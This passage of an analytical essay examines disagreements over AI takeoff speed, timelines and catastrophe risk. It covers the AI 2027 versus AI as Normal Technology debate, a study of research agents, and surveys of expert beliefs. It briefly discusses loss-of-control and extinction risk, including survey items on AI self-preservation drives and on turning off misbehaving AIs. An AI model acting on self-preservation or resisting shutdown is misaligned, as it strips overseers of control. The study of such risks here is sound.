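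Experience can also be hard to pass on. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, thought AI engineers could make its research go about ten times as fast. He said plenty of algorithmic improvements were left to find but was hesitant to go into detail, so the others couldn't check part of his case. Still, shared experience doesn't guarantee agreement. Erdil and Barnett were colleagues at Epoch AI when they recorded its *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, and their dates for major milestones differed by a factor of two or three.

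Finally, the wish to look consistent in public is unlikely to be the main reason people don't change their minds. In these conversations, Kokotajlo, for example, readily admitted that he had been wrong about how quickly companies would turn research into products. Participants in the 2023 study appeared under pseudonyms, and they barely changed their views either.

### Changes that came later

More than a year after the timelines dialogue, Cotra wrote that her timelines had shortened substantially. Erdil had shortened his median from 40 years to 30, and in April 2025 he gave a date of around 2045. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027, so the other two had moved towards him.

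They moved because AI improved faster than they had expected, not because of anything Kokotajlo wrote during those three hours. Cotra said the main reason was that AI's performance on tasks lasting a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected. She had named a different development, a leap in transfer learning, as a crux. She did not move all the way to Kokotajlo's view because she had also expected assistants that could book flights and restaurants, and these had not appeared.

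The dialogue did leave a record that made such surprises easier to see. Erdil had written that AI might win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and it took less than two. He had also expected individual AI companies to earn around $30 billion a year after ten years. A reader calculated from OpenAI's growth that the company could reach that figure in three years, and Erdil singled out this point when explaining his new forecast.

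In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo judged that the world had reached roughly stage 4 of his scenario, a few months late. Another participant had warned earlier that the stages were too vague for anyone to be sure when they had happened. Kokotajlo and Erdil found a clearer test over dinner after the dialogue. Kokotajlo has ideas for machine-learning experiments but doesn't code, so they asked when AI could carry out most of those experiments in place of the engineers he would need. He thought this would probably happen within four years, while Erdil thought it would probably take more than fifteen.

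Kokotajlo and others have since repeated the scenario exercise several times. Participants told them that writing down their own median scenario was more valuable than the discussion, so later versions mostly left the discussion out.

Outsiders can now partly apply the test that Cotra and Narayanan arrived at in their discussion. Some of the information that Cotra had asked Narayanan to imagine having has since come from METR's 2026 investigation inside Anthropic and the company's own figures on how much of its research AI does. But Narayanan had agreed to a more demanding standard, that AI be trusted to lead teams and spend large amounts of money across a company, so he could accept Anthropic's figures and still think it hasn't been met.

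## The exchange between the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Narayanan and his co-author Kapoor have had a longer exchange with Kokotajlo's group. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* happened to come out within two weeks of each other in April 2025, and readers soon treated them as opposites. By September, Kapoor had debated Kokotajlo and Lifland, and Narayanan had debated Kokotajlo. On a podcast with one of these opponents, Kokotajlo conceded that his well-known 2021 forecasts, though strikingly accurate about the technology, were mostly wrong about its effects on society.

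### A difference of paradigm

Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the summer of 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group called its biggest disagreement with them "paradigmatic". It expected AI to start a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of its limits would no longer matter. The reply disputes six claims, three of which bear on takeoff: that people will adopt advanced AI slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that AI can't far surpass people at most things.

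Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals' caution in adopting AI. The AI Futures Project answered that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argued that they mostly did so without going through their institutions. It added that the *AI 2027* scenario needs only AI companies, the government and the armed forces to adopt AI early, so it would not be delayed even if hospitals took decades.

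Narayanan and Kapoor had cited the time self-driving cars need to gather experience on the road as an example of a limit on how fast AI can advance. The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argued that AI takes longer because it learns less from each example, and that forecasters can include this difference in a model as a parameter. Narayanan and Kapoor think such models leave out a mechanism, so they see a disagreement about the model's structure where the AI Futures Project sees one about a parameter's value.

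The teenagers may be a poor comparison, though. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles commented that students make the right movements, even counterintuitive ones, without anyone explaining them. The students may be using abilities that evolution gave them. If so, the hours a person needs are weak evidence of how quickly AI could learn the same skill.

### Why the reply missed its target

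Narayanan and Kapoor answered that September in a guide to their views, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They felt that the reply, which they attributed to Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, mostly talked past them. In their view, self-improvement was a crux for Alexander but not for them, because the main limits on AI lie outside it, in regulation and in how organisations work, and AI can't remove those by improving its own design. But self-improvement seems to be at least a partial crux for them too, since they say in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

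Narayanan and Kapoor gave forecasting as an example of the misunderstanding. They had predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that there was no evolutionary pressure to push human forecasting to its limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking of people with good polls, training and computers, possibly including AI, not of a biological limit. Both sides agree that people forecast better with better tools. They still dispute how much better AI alone would do than a trained team with simple tools. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that even after several readings they couldn't tell exactly where they and Alexander disagreed.

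The two sides also disagree about how doctors use AI today. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The 12 per cent figure doesn't necessarily contradict the 76 per cent figure, because the surveys may have counted different uses. Neither figure measures how often AI changed a patient's treatment.

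Many people have looked for a position between the two groups. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is hard because each view rests on its own account of how technology affects society, so someone who combines conclusions from both may contradict themselves. They also think that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about everything.

This seems too strong. "AI as Normal Technology" itself says that AI's effects would be slow even if research on AI methods became arbitrarily fast. That allows for a mixture in which AI companies soon automate their research but hospitals still take decades to change.

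The AI Futures Project also wanted dates from Narayanan and Kapoor. The two said the world in 2027 would look much like 2025, but declined to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045 because they think people's choices could still lead to radically different futures. The AI Futures Project guessed from one of Narayanan and Kapoor's historical analogies that the pair expected their picture to hold for 50 to 100 years, but stressed that this was only a guess. Without dates, it is hard to say what would count as a failed prediction.

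### The workshop and the joint essay

The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe lasted a day and a half in July 2025. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. The three tried to find something about the near future on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised that they couldn't.

Carlini then drafted an essay about what the two groups had in common, and he, Kapoor, Larsen, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan revised it until they all accepted it. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The essay uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

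| Shared prediction | What they still disagree about |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI will spread gradually, and automating part of AI research will speed it up, but not dramatically | Kokotajlo's group think AI may stop being "normal" somewhat before strong AGI |
| If strong AGI arrives within a decade and people deploy it, the results won't be normal | How likely this is |
| AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | How much this shows about real work |
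| Even at the end of 2029, AI may not reliably manage simple tasks such as booking a flight to Paris | Kokotajlo's group expect a solution, probably within ten years; Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer |
| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | Medians of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland); Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it any time soon |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |

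AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology also agreed on several policies. For example, both supported independent audits of AI companies and said governments should watch for an intelligence explosion that a company keeps secret.

Some of these predictions are weak. For example, the six wrote only that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't book flights reliably. Two people could both agree with that even if one put the chance of reliable booking by 2029 at 30 per cent and the other at 70. The workshop was designed to find strongly held disagreements, so it could easily have missed moderate ones like this.

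### In the laboratory or in the world

The main remaining disagreement is about whether companies can build strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone will, for instance by making language models larger. They consider AGI a property of both a system and its environment, so they think building it requires feedback from the world, which limits the speed of progress. Kokotajlo and his coauthors think today's methods are leading towards strong AGI, and that progress will speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

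Suppose Nadia and Tom both expect that in 2029 AI will pass every accountancy exam but still make serious mistakes on some tax returns. Nadia thinks automated researchers will then find a way for AI to learn any job from a few examples, so AI will master accountancy and most other professions within a year. Tom thinks the mistakes come from rare cases that companies discover only by handling real returns, one tax season at a time, and that every profession has a similar problem. They make the same predictions up to 2029 but disagree by decades about when AI will master most professions, so checking their predictions over the next few years wouldn't show which of them is right.

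Some measurements could help sooner. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether AI's *sample efficiency* (how well it learns a new task from limited data) improves as companies automate their research. If it rises quickly, Nadia's view becomes more plausible. They also suggest measuring how useful training in simulation is in the real world. But they knew of no benchmarks for the most sophisticated parts of AI research, such as proposing experiments and setting a direction, and warn that evidence of progress on these might not appear until shortly before full automation.

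### The shared predictions in 2026

The prediction about benchmarks has held up so far. Narayanan, Kapoor and others wrote in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that models had started to saturate most major benchmarks. Both sides expected this, so it doesn't favour either side.

The evidence on ordinary tasks is mixed. An AI agent built and published an iPhone app almost without help. But in May the journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI could not yet do any 2022 job from beginning to end. Thompson added that economic growth was average and unemployment low, and thought this fitted the view of AI as normal technology. It fits the other view equally well, because Kokotajlo's group also expected AI to be a normal technology until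 it approached strong AGI.

The two groups agreed that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, but that agreement may not have lasted. Kokotajlo's group had accepted it "only barely". A year later, Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to the essay's definition of strong AGI, and the chance of reaching it before 2029 must be at least as high. Narayanan and Kapoor still thought in 2026 that runaway superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent. The two groups may therefore now disagree strongly about the near term, although they didn't at the workshop.

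### Can agents do open-ended research?

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested an ability that matters a great deal to the dispute. Kapoor is a co-lead author and Narayanan is the last author, but nobody who wrote *AI 2027* took part.

The researchers took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that developers can adjust separately. The second was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data has become less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of access to the model and additional computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

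They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled nearly all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The human authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But one agent, which had planned to explore for 42 hours, settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued from a few failed attempts that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their $3,000 unspent.

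Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar problems, except that this agent spent all its money in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have affected the design and interpretation. They published the reviews so that others could check their judgement, and the faults the reviewers describe are serious enough that bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. A bigger limitation is that they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had restricted the model's ability to do advanced AI research. The results may therefore understate what AI can do inside AI companies.

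Even if the findings hold up, both groups can explain them. In *AI 2027*, AI masters coding before it develops good research taste, so an agent that runs experiments well but chooses them badly could be partway through that scenario. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan treat poor judgement as an unresolved bottleneck and warn that more may follow. They argue that if the bottlenecks persist, making the parts that AI can do a hundred times faster would speed up research as a whole only slightly. But if those parts make up 99 per cent of the work, research would go about fifty times as fast.

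Companies might not need open-ended research. Agents have already beaten experts at some tasks with a fixed score, such as improving the training of small language models, and enough of these gains might produce much better AI. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such gains to make AI more efficient but not to cause explosive progress. Others are more impressed by the overall trend. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. IFP, an American think tank, examined the letter and concluded that rapid progress towards full automation "has empirical support".

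In their joint essay, the two groups promised to keep working on metrics that would show early which of their futures was coming. The open-world evaluations and the research study both belong to CRUX, a project that Narayanan and Kapoor help lead, and nobody from *AI 2027* is an author of either. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to repeat the research study regularly with newer models and say they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team. If Kokotajlo or Lifland joined, both sides could forecast the reviewers' scores before each round, but they would also need to agree in advance on what a good paper would show about takeoff.

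## Whether beliefs about takeoff, timelines and catastrophe come in packages

How fast AI takes off, when powerful AI arrives and how likely catastrophe is are separate questions. Maria expects AGI late and a fast takeoff, Peter expects it early and a slow one, and either could think AI will be easy to control. But many people's views on the three questions seem to come as a package. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are wrong about AI, they will probably be wrong about everything. Yudkowsky expects an abrupt takeoff, expects powerful AI sooner than Christiano does, and thinks catastrophe is almost certain. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects gradual development, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk as zero. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.)

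Suppose a survey finds that people who expect a fast takeoff are also more worried about catastrophe. They may be worried because they expect a fast takeoff, in which case evidence for a slow one should reassure them. Or both beliefs may come from a third, such as the view that intelligence is a single, powerful ability that a few insights could unlock. Someone who thinks this may expect AI to improve suddenly and to be hard to control, and might stay worried even after learning that takeoff will be slow. People may also join groups that already hold both beliefs, or pick up both from colleagues. If so, the correlation should be much weaker among people in the same group.

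The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project mapped the arguments about AI as linked hypotheses, so that one assumption can influence several beliefs. General assumptions about intelligence, based partly on analogies such as human evolution, feed into separate estimates of when advanced AI will arrive and how suddenly it will improve, and both affect the estimated risk of catastrophe. The map shows how one belief could support another, but people may not have reached their own beliefs that way.

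### What follows from what

A fast takeoff leaves less time to correct mistakes. Suppose engineers need six months to fix each serious fault they find in AI systems. In a ten-year takeoff they could fix twenty, one after another, but in the nine months that *AI 2027* allows they could fix only one. AI could help with the repairs, so a lot depends on whether safety research speeds up as much as other AI research. Parliaments and courts probably won't speed up much.

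A fast takeoff can also turn a short lead into a large one. If AI's capability doubles every year, a project three months ahead of its rival has AI that is 19 per cent more capable. If it doubles every two weeks, the same project's AI is about 90 times more capable. The lead grows this way only if the rival can't copy the leader's discoveries, and LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread quickly. A large lead could also reduce the risk, because a project with no close rivals has time to stop and test its AI.

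Early arrival raises the risk because researchers and governments have less time to prepare, but it doesn't clearly imply a fast takeoff. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times larger in 2038 than in 2028, so an AGI that arrived early would have fewer chips to run on and might improve more slowly. But high returns to research could make AGI arrive sooner, by speeding up the work that leads to it, and also shorten the takeoff. Two people who disagree only about *r* could therefore disagree about both arrival and speed, even if they share a worldview.

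Any correlation between forecasts of when AGI will arrive and estimates of catastrophic risk is partly arithmetic, because surveys usually ask about catastrophe before a certain date. Suppose two people think AGI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives, but one gives it a 90 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and the other 30 per cent. Their estimates of the risk by 2100 will be 18 and 6 per cent, although they agree about how dangerous AGI is.

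Public estimates are even harder to compare. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of human extinction at 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Williams's figure implies that very dangerous AI will probably arrive within those three years, whereas Irving's could fit any timeline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that people use "doom" for outcomes as different as extinction and humanity's permanent loss of power.

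### How much difference people think speed makes

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The table gives their median forecasts.

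| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. The question defines rapid progress as AI that rivals the best people by 2030. This combines early arrival with fast progress, so the answers can't show which worries the experts more.

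The link looks too weak to explain most of the disagreement about risk. Suppose Ruth and Sam both accept the figures for 2100, which put the risk at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. If Ruth gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance and Sam gives it 60, with slow progress the only alternative, Ruth will put the overall risk at 2.8 per cent and Sam at 6.8. Even someone who switched from being certain of slow progress to being certain of rapid progress would raise their estimate only fivefold. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median was more than 150 times the skeptics'. That study asked about a different and worse event, but the change of event is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

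The fivefold figure may be too low. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argued that the slow scenario in an earlier round described something close to AGI by 2030. If experts read the 2026 slow scenario the same way, they were comparing fast progress with even faster progress.

### Tools and agents

The forecasts above show what experts think follows from rapid progress, but to find out whether beliefs go together, researchers have to compare different people's answers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and received 111 replies. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the study.

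Field wrote nine statements based on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for five of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
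| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two. Field called this cluster "AI as a controllable tool". The last two statements belonged to a second cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People with the tool view tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety research.

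The clusters group answers rather than people. Field connected two answers if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. At 0.25, if the answers follow a bell curve, someone above average on one question has a 58 per cent chance of being above average on the other, compared with 50 per cent if the answers are unrelated. Most people could easily hold a mixture of the two views, and many did. In the survey, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both if the same people rated both statements. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes Field's result as two polarised camps, which is stronger than these data support.

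Social sorting by profession probably explains part of the pattern. Safety researchers stand out in the table, but there were very few of them, apparently only seven, since all their averages are multiples of one-seventh. The difference between them and everyone else would alone produce a correlation of only about 0.13 between thinking the risks are overstated and thinking we can turn AI off. That is about half the minimum Field required, so the tool cluster probably also reflects differences among academics and industry researchers.

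Field suggested that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation, and people who are already worried may be more likely to read about AI safety. Reading one of four short articles barely changed anyone's answers. Field took this as evidence that worldviews are robust, but only 87 people reached that part of the survey, about 22 per article, and they read for less than five minutes.

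The survey had no question about takeoff speed, and its "timelines" were the dates when respondents thought companies *should* build AGI. The item closest to a forecast of when AGI will arrive was the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, which combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities.

### Arrival, speed and risk in the same people

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* found that people who expected AGI earlier tended to be more worried about existential risk. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median date of 2033 for AGI and a median risk of 25 per cent that humanity would die out or permanently lose power by 2100. The correlation between date and risk was −0.25, but with so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to zero.

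The correlation might be stronger in a more varied group. Half the dates fell between 2031 and 2036, which makes the effect of different dates hard to see. One reader pointed out that people who expect AGI much later are less likely to become AI safety leaders. Others complained that the organisers had mostly invited people from one intellectual circle. If so, sorting between circles can't easily explain the correlation, which is some evidence for the other two explanations. The survey also didn't ask about takeoff speed.

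Grace and colleagues asked about takeoff, timelines and catastrophe, but each respondent saw only some of the questions. In 2023, 299 people rated the argument for an intelligence explosion, and 1,321 estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. If the survey assigned these questions independently, about 140 people answered both, enough to detect a correlation of around 0.25.

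Timelines and takeoff speed seem only loosely connected in the survey's medians, since timelines shifted a lot between 2022 and 2023 while takeoff forecasts didn't change. Optimists and pessimists also overlapped in their forecasts. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes the same.

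In all three surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. If expecting human-level AI sooner makes people more worried, the researchers who studied in Asia should also be more worried, unless something else about their background offsets the effect.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel allows a rougher comparison. In April and May, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters were also the most likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (70 per cent, against 58 per cent of experts and 42 per cent of the public). Yet in the next round they gave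 the highest median probability that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050 (70 per cent, against 62 per cent for experts and 35 per cent for the public).

So the groups that expected faster progress expected both more benefit and more harm. This looks more like a belief that AI will have large effects than a fear of AI. Individuals within each group could still show the opposite pattern, and neither report compares each person's timeline with their estimate of risk.

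Concern about fast AI progress extends beyond AI safety circles. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. Over half put the risk of losing control of AI at or above the level they considered acceptable. But the respondents who expected fast progress and those who saw this much risk could be largely different people. For example, if 60 per cent held one belief and 55 per cent the other, as few as 15 per cent could hold both.

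### People who break the pattern

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff but is very worried about catastrophe. In early 2022 he gave a hard takeoff a 30 per cent chance, and *The Economics of p(doom)* lists his estimate of catastrophe as about 50 per cent. Even if a hard takeoff were certain to end in catastrophe, he would have to put the risk after a gradual one at about 29 per cent or more to reach 50. The second figure is second-hand and may date from a different time, but he clearly doesn't think a gradual takeoff is safe. The gradual takeoff he expects could also be over in a few years, leaving little time to correct mistakes.

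At least 11 of the 25 AI researchers interviewed in 2025 considered automated AI research a severe risk but doubted that it would cause explosive growth.

Hanson breaks the pattern in the other direction. His growth model allows for output that doubles every week or two, but he sees little chance of one AI overtaking everyone else, even in a fast takeoff.

Cotra describes a more common exception, people who expect AGI very soon but aren't very worried because they expect a slow takeoff. They still link takeoff speed to risk, but their short timelines don't fit the usual package.

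These cases show that people can hold some of the three beliefs without the others by rejecting a particular step in the argument, such as the claim that rivals won't be able to copy the leader. This would be harder to explain if a worldview fixed all three beliefs at once. The cases don't show how common such combinations are.

### Whether "worldview" explains anything

If beliefs about takeoff, timelines and risk each had a correlation of 0.25 with the other two, a hidden worldview with a correlation of 0.5 with each belief would produce this pattern, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But that worldview would account for only a quarter of the variation between people in each belief. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the total variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between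 experts.

Fitting the three correlations with a shared worldview would prove very little. The explanation has three adjustable numbers, one for how strongly the worldview affects each belief, and only three correlations to match. It could fit almost any three positive correlations, including ones that arose because people copied their friends. With four beliefs, it would have four adjustable numbers and six correlations to match, so it could fail.

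More specific disagreements may also explain much of why people differ about AI risk. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the premises behind opinions about AI in interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. *Why They Disagree* also separates *root* disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were resolved. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, agreed about current technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagreed about questions such as how fast new capabilities would arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

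If those are the real causes of the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy, "worldview" adds little to the explanation. But Koçak and colleagues studied what people said in public and make no claim about why they believed it. For 76 per cent of the conclusions, the language models also had to supply at least one premise the speaker had left unstated. A worldview could still determine which premises someone finds plausible.

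For now, "worldview" is mostly a label for the correlations between these beliefs. Field identified the two worldviews from the same answers they are supposed to explain, and the 2023 study settled on worldview largely by eliminating other explanations. Researchers could measure worldview separately by asking people about long theoretical arguments on subjects other than AI, as that study suggested. If worldview is the common cause, the answers should predict all three beliefs, and the correlations between the beliefs should nearly disappear among people who gave the same answer. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* covered arrival, speed and risk in one brief questionnaire in 2012 and 2013, so adding a fourth question shouldn't be difficult.

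## Deference, selection and psychological explanations

People may hold a view of takeoff for reasons that have little to do with the arguments. They may have copied it from someone they respect, they may work in a field that mostly attracts people who already hold it, or they may want it to be true. Any of these could lead a group to share views on takeoff, timelines and risk even if no worldview connected the three.

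### Whom people defer to

To *defer* to someone is to adopt their view because you trust their judgement, without checking all their reasons. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey of 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, which Clarke analysed with McCaffary. In October 2022, the respondents ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines.

Respondents most often named Cotra and themselves, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, came next, each with at least about twice as many mentions as anyone below them. When Clarke and McCaffary gave more points for a first choice than for a third, the order changed slightly but the overall picture did not.

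Deference may be more concentrated than it appears. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments, so someone who defers to all three may be relying on nearly a single view. A commenter on the results also suggested that some of the people chosen less often were deferring to those chosen more often.

The answer "myself" is the hardest to interpret. One respondent admitted to perhaps being too eager to claim an independent view, when much of it came from spending time with a group and picking up their beliefs. The respondents were also volunteers, and they ranked people without saying how much weight they gave each. The survey didn't ask about takeoff, but Christiano, Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky are also among the main sources of views on it. Outsiders have even less data for checking a takeoff forecast.

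### Ten forecasts from two sources

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that people were treating one another's timelines as independent when all of them came from the same ten or so people. He worried that this would make everyone overconfident.

Suppose two researchers independently estimate when superintelligence will arrive, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of ten years. Averaging the two estimates reduces the error because their mistakes partly cancel out. The table shows what happens when other people copy these estimates.

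| Forecasts in the average | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| Two independent estimates | 7.1 years |
| Ten independent estimates | 3.2 years |
| Ten forecasts, five copied from each researcher | 7.1 years |
| The same ten, if each person gives 10% weight to an independent estimate of their own | 6.4 years |
| Ten forecasts, eight copied from one researcher and two from the other | 8.2 years |

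Ten forecasts that copy two sources are hardly more accurate than the two sources. If eight of the ten copy the more popular source, the average of the ten is less accurate than the average of the two, because it gives that source four times as much weight only for being popular.

Copying has an even larger effect on confidence. Suppose you start with even odds on a fast takeoff, and each independent expert who expects one doubles your odds. Ten such experts would raise your odds to 1,024 to 1. If the ten were repeating what two people had told them, your odds should be only 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

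Deference can therefore explain why so many people hold the same few views and why the disagreement looks like one between camps, but not why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree. Forecasters also don't always copy others. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion of *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*, a 2012 study of past AI predictions, had the impression that the predictors very rarely cited one another and that many of the predictions were individual guesses.

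### How far to defer to Yudkowsky

In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He wrote it after Yudkowsky published an essay saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. The essay contained no significant new arguments but still caused a big reaction, which Garfinkel took as evidence of how much people defer to Yudkowsky.

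Garfinkel's case rests mainly on Yudkowsky's past predictions. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights to build a self-improving AI. Since then, progress in AI has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel adds that the early arguments for AI risk relied on a sudden takeoff, and that many researchers later stopped being convinced by the case for one. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of catastrophe at around 50 per cent at the time, which Garfinkel thinks was far higher than the arguments justified.

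Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked these examples and that a full list would look better. The selection matters a lot, because anyone who makes bold predictions for 25 years will get some of them badly wrong. His list predates the Mathematical Olympiad result, on which Yudkowsky's forecast beat Christiano's. Garfinkel's main text also attributes to Yudkowsky the idea of growth by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, but a footnote shows that Yudkowsky had largely rejected that idea in his debate with Hanson.

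Ngo replied that people who develop new ideas end up with mixed records, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and pointed out that the effective altruism community had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Ngo also saw a problem with rewarding people for cautious estimates. Some people state their own view, while others state an average of everyone's. If we trust the second group more, we end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others.

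Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that exact probabilities matter to anyone who has to make decisions now. For a funder considering a project to prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone, the project matters in only one case in 10,000 if AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone anyway, but in more than half of cases if the chance is below 50 per cent. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky's estimate was 99.99 per cent, though others in the discussion guessed it was around 95. Ngo's solution was to let Yudkowsky's worldview influence the decisions that matter most under that worldview, without adopting his answer to every question.

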